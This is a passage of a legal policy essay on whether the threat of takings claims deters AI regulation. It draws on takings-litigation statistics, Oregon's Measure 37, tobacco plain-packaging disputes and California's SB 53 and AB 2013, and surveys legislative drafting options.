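*An empirical study of implicit takings* (Krier and Sterk, 2016) examined more than 2,000 reported decisions by state and lower federal courts from 1979 to 2012. Claims against regulation almost always failed. When a government flooded land or damaged it while running a public service, such as a road or a sewer, the owners won 30.3 to 33.3 per cent of cases, more than three times the rate for regulation.

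Owners almost never won by showing only that a rule had reduced their property's value. Those who won usually showed that the rule had interfered with something they were already doing. By analogy, a developer may have a better chance of winning if officials withdraw a model that customers are using than if they block one before its launch.

Other studies also found low success rates:

- **Federal appeals courts.** Thrasher (2025), in *Daunting Odds*, counted 366 decisions on regulatory takings over almost fifty years. Owners won 24 of them, or 6.6 per cent. The property-rights blog inversecondemnation blames the *Penn Central* test.
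- **The total-wipeout rule.** Brown and Merriam (2023), in *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas*, reviewed more than 1,700 state and federal cases and found that claims under this rule succeeded in 1.6 per cent.
- **State courts.** Pacific Legal Foundation's *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings* covers more than 200 cases and reports that owners almost always lost. The foundation wants courts to change the test, but its finding agrees with the academic ones.

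Owen's study is the most useful for a federal AI rule because he followed cases from filing to the end, including settlements, instead of relying only on published opinions. Most of the successful claims came from people whose land the government had physically affected, for example by turning an old railway into a public path. Only four regulatory claims succeeded. Owners won none of the 12 intellectual property cases. Only three cases involved a Fortune 1000 company. Owen thinks sophisticated companies have better ways to resolve disputes with regulators.

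These figures show that a regulator who worries a lot about takings claims is probably overestimating the risk, but they do not rule out that the claims affect what regulators do. Owners may win few cases because fear of claims already keeps officials from adopting the rules most likely to count as takings. Owen acknowledges that his data cannot reveal actions that the government avoided or changed for fear of a claim. Krier concludes that deterrence plays little role in most regulatory cases, but he is describing judges' apparent preference for letting voters control regulators, and he did not measure how regulators behave.

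A small chance of a very large award can also deter regulators. If a claim for $900 million had a 6.6 per cent chance of success, its expected cost would be about $59 million. This figure is only an illustration, since most of the cases behind the percentage concerned land, and a large sum does not make a weak claim stronger. But a cautious official might focus on the $900 million and give little weight to the low chance of success.

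### When Oregon had to pay or waive its rules

Oregon's Measure 37 was close to an experiment on what governments do when the duty to pay is nearly certain. Voters passed it in November 2004 by 61 to 39 per cent. If a land-use rule had reduced the value of someone's property since they bought it, the government had to pay for the loss or waive the rule. An owner who was still subject to the rule 180 days after making a claim could sue for compensation and legal fees.

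*What is Driving Measure 37 Claims in Oregon?* (Martin, Merrick and colleagues, 2007) reports that by December 2006, owners had filed claims on more than 7,500 properties covering over 750,000 acres. It identifies only one award of compensation. The owners thought it too small, so they withdrew their claim and filed a bigger one. Most local governments waived their rules instead of paying, because they had no compensation fund, had no clear way to value the losses and faced a serious risk of having to pay the owners' legal fees.

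The state's figures are slightly lower because they include only claims filed with the state. The Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development's *Ballot Measures 37 (2004) and 49 (2007) Outcomes and Effects* (2011) reports 6,857 claims, in which owners demanded a total of more than $17 billion, and 416 lawsuits involving the state.

In 2007, voters passed Measure 49, which retroactively voided the earlier waivers and usually let eligible owners build up to three homes, or as many as ten if they could prove a large enough loss. One group of owners in Clackamas County had sought or received permission for 14,451 new homes under the first measure and got 1,145 under the second. Under Measure 49, governments still had to either pay owners or waive new rules that restricted housing, farming or forestry. The Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development reported in 2011 that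 this requirement had already influenced some proposals for new rules.

This is the best evidence that a duty to pay can stop governments from enforcing their rules, but it is also evidence against the simple version of fiscal illusion. Officials waived rules in bulk because they had no money to pay with, not because they had carefully compared each rule's value with its cost.

But Measure 37 was much harsher on governments than the Takings Clause is. An owner had to show only that a rule had reduced the property's value, whereas developers often lose under *Penn Central* even after showing a large loss. The measure also exempted rules that protected public health and safety, and a government would describe most AI safety rules that way. Oregon's experience is therefore much better evidence of what might happen if Congress or the courts made compensation nearly automatic than of how AI regulators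 would act under current law.

### Unpublished drug trials

Drug regulation offers evidence about secrets rather than land. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives detailed reports on the trials of every new medicine but has traditionally published little of them. In 2018 it began a pilot scheme to publish parts of the reports for some newly approved drugs if the manufacturers agreed. It ended the scheme in 2020, after publishing documents for one drug. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, adopted a policy of publishing trial reports in 2014, and in 2020 the European Court of Justice rejected two companies' attempts to keep theirs secret.

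Fear of takings claims might explain some of American regulators' caution about releasing companies' documents, but other laws explain it more directly. An FDA official who reveals a trade secret without authority can go to prison, and freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information from required disclosure. The FDA also showed in 2025 that it could have been disclosing more, when it published redacted versions of more than 200 letters explaining why it had initially refused to approve particular drugs.

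The better evidence comes from Oregon's drug-price law, under which the state agency had not published any of the information that manufacturers claimed as trade secrets. The state's lawyer acknowledged that PhRMA's lawsuit might have contributed to that restraint. If it did, the association gained several years of secrecy from a case it then lost on appeal. An AI developer could hope for the same result from an agency that has discretion over publication, but not under AB 2013, which makes developers publish their own summaries.

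### Cigarette packets and investment treaties

Foreign investors can sometimes claim compensation under a treaty as well as under a country's own law. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before a panel of arbitrators if the government expropriates the company's investment or treats it unfairly. Tobacco companies brought such claims against laws on cigarette packets, and this is the clearest public example of a government delaying regulation because of a legal threat.

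In 2011 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging, which replaces a brand's logos and colours with a standard design and health warnings. Tobacco companies first argued that the law acquired their trademarks without fair payment, which Australia's constitution forbids. Australia's High Court rejected that claim in 2012 by six votes to one, because the government had restricted the trademarks but gained no property. American courts distinguish between banning goods and taking them in much the same way.

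Philip Morris Asia, based in Hong Kong, also brought a claim under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In December 2015 the arbitrators dismissed it without deciding whether plain packaging was an expropriation. The company had acquired its stake in the Australian business after the government announced the policy, and the arbitrators found it had done so to use the treaty. In a separate case, Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on large health warnings and on selling several versions of one brand. It lost in July 2016, and the arbitrators ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

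New Zealand's government announced in February 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging for tobacco, but said it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after arbitrators ruled on Australia's, and it took effect in March 2018. Because the government gave its reason at the time, this is unusually direct evidence that the threat of legal claims delayed a policy. Britain and Ireland faced the same threat but both passed plain-packaging laws in March 2015, before the arbitrators had ruled.

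A country that hosts few AI companies might delay a release ban if a large American developer threatened a treaty claim, as New Zealand delayed plain packaging for tobacco. The cases are weaker evidence about regulators in Washington or Sacramento, because an American company cannot normally use an investment treaty against its own government. Delay would also matter more for AI, because a developer might release several generations of models in three years, while New Zealand's three-year wait left a familiar product on the shelves.

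### What shaped the AI laws

If takings claims deter AI regulation, signs of this might appear in the laws themselves. The obvious candidate is the right to redact trade secrets in California's SB 53. Sokhansanj calls it a "safety valve" when describing its effect on takings claims, but there appears to be no public evidence that legislators added it because lawyers had warned them about the Takings Clause.

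Other reasons are at least as likely. The same provision also covers security and public safety, which have nothing to do with compensation. Developers lobby to keep their secrets whether or not they could win a lawsuit, and legislators may think a fair law should protect those secrets. xAI's case cannot have been the cause, since Newsom signed SB 53 three months before the company sued.

AB 2013 is evidence against deterrence. California passed it only a year earlier without any right to redact, which is hard to explain if the legislature strongly feared takings claims, and the state then defended the law in court. The federal government did not seem worried about such claims either when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

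Musser explains the popularity of disclosure laws without mentioning compensation. He says legislators turned to transparency because they did not know how to write stricter rules or could not get them enacted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for catastrophic harm, before signing the milder SB 53. Musser also thinks most current proposals cover information too general to threaten trade secrets. The deterrent effect may therefore be hard to see, because legislators have rarely tried to make public anything valuable enough to provoke a strong takings claim.

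### The price of winning

A regulator who expects to win may still want to avoid being sued. Australia spent about A$24 million defending plain packaging against Philip Morris Asia and recovered only about half. Uruguay needed help with its legal costs from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue can afford litigation more easily than a state agency with a few lawyers who understand AI.

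Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, illustrates how a case can be costly even when the state is likely to win. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that supports California against xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), expected the courts to favour the state. He still called the cost of such challenges "significant", and worried that repeated requests for injunctions would make AI laws stop and start unpredictably. So far that has not happened to AB 2013, because the trial judge refused to suspend it, so the company had to comply during the case.

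Transformer also reports that the lawyers worry more about the company's free-speech argument than its takings argument. A broad ruling that the First Amendment restricts compelled disclosure could threaten nearly every transparency law, while a ruling that AB 2013 takes trade secrets would probably not threaten SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A state that redesigns its law only to avoid takings claims may avoid very little litigation, because a developer can bring the free-speech claim in the same complaint.

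### Drafting around the problem

Musser proposes four ways for legislators to reduce the risk, and confidential access to information is a fifth. Each has drawbacks. Suppose a state's legislators fear that developers are training models on unpublished research about dangerous viruses. Their first draft of a bill would require every developer to publish the sources of its biological data, some of which are valuable secrets.

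Musser would first ask whether the state needs to require publication. It could instead set a performance standard, such as a ban on selling any model that gives testers useful help in making a dangerous virus, and the developer would keep its sources secret. But a test can miss a danger that an outside scientist would spot in the data, and a developer may train its model to pass without making it much safer.

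Some goals are also hard to express as a number. Musser's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Computer scientists have proved that no such program can meet several intuitive definitions of fairness at once if reoffending rates differ between groups. A legislature that sets a standard must choose one definition and defend it, which may be why many have preferred disclosure. A performance standard also leaves some takings risk, because a developer whose model fails can claim that a ban on its release is a taking. The state would have a stronger defense against that claim, since it could cite the failed test as proof of danger.

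If the state collects the information, it can decline to promise secrecy, which would weaken a later claim under *Monsanto*. But developers would then reveal as little as they could, and a court might still find that the state had imposed an unconstitutional condition. Musser stresses that the law should at least be clear about what officials may publish and when. The state could promise to keep the sources secret unless it finds a specific danger that people can avoid only by knowing the sources. That would give developers some reason to be candid while warning them that the promise has limits.

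His third proposal is to base his recommended compensation procedure on arbitration, because a court would be less likely to question an arbitrator's figure. He takes the idea from the pesticide law in *Monsanto*, but under that law a rival that relied on Monsanto's data had to pay for it. If a state publishes a developer's sources to everyone, no particular rival can be billed, so the state itself must pay. Experience with Measure 37 suggests that officials would waive the rule if claims were easy to make and the fund were empty. A legislature that chooses arbitration should therefore set money aside in advance and require proof that the information was secret. It must also accept that each publication may cost money, which could be reason enough to publish less.

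The fourth proposal is to prepare for a court challenge, and Musser points to the defences for emergencies and public health. The emergency argument fits a sudden order to reveal a data source during an outbreak much better than a permanent duty to file reports. The health argument fits the virus example well, but Massachusetts made a similar argument about cigarettes and lost. A state relying on it should gather its evidence before passing the law, especially on why a narrower disclosure would not work. That takes time and expertise, and the state may still lose. Musser offers these proposals as ways to manage risk, not as predictions of what courts will do.

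Confidential access avoids most of the difficulty. State scientists could inspect the sources in private, order the developer to remove dangerous material and publish their conclusions without revealing any secret. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 similarly requires the state to leave trade secrets out of the public reports it bases on developers' information. With confidential access, however, the public has to trust the officials, who may miss something, become too friendly with the companies or lack the skill to understand what they see. The state could reduce that problem by letting independent scientists join the inspection under a duty of confidence.

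The public loses little when only officials can see information about dangerous virus research, since publishing the sources might help the wrong people find them. The loss is greater when members of the public need the information. An illustrator who wants to know whether a developer copied her drawings learns nothing from a report she can't read. To help her, a legislature has to make some of the information public and accept some risk of a takings claim.
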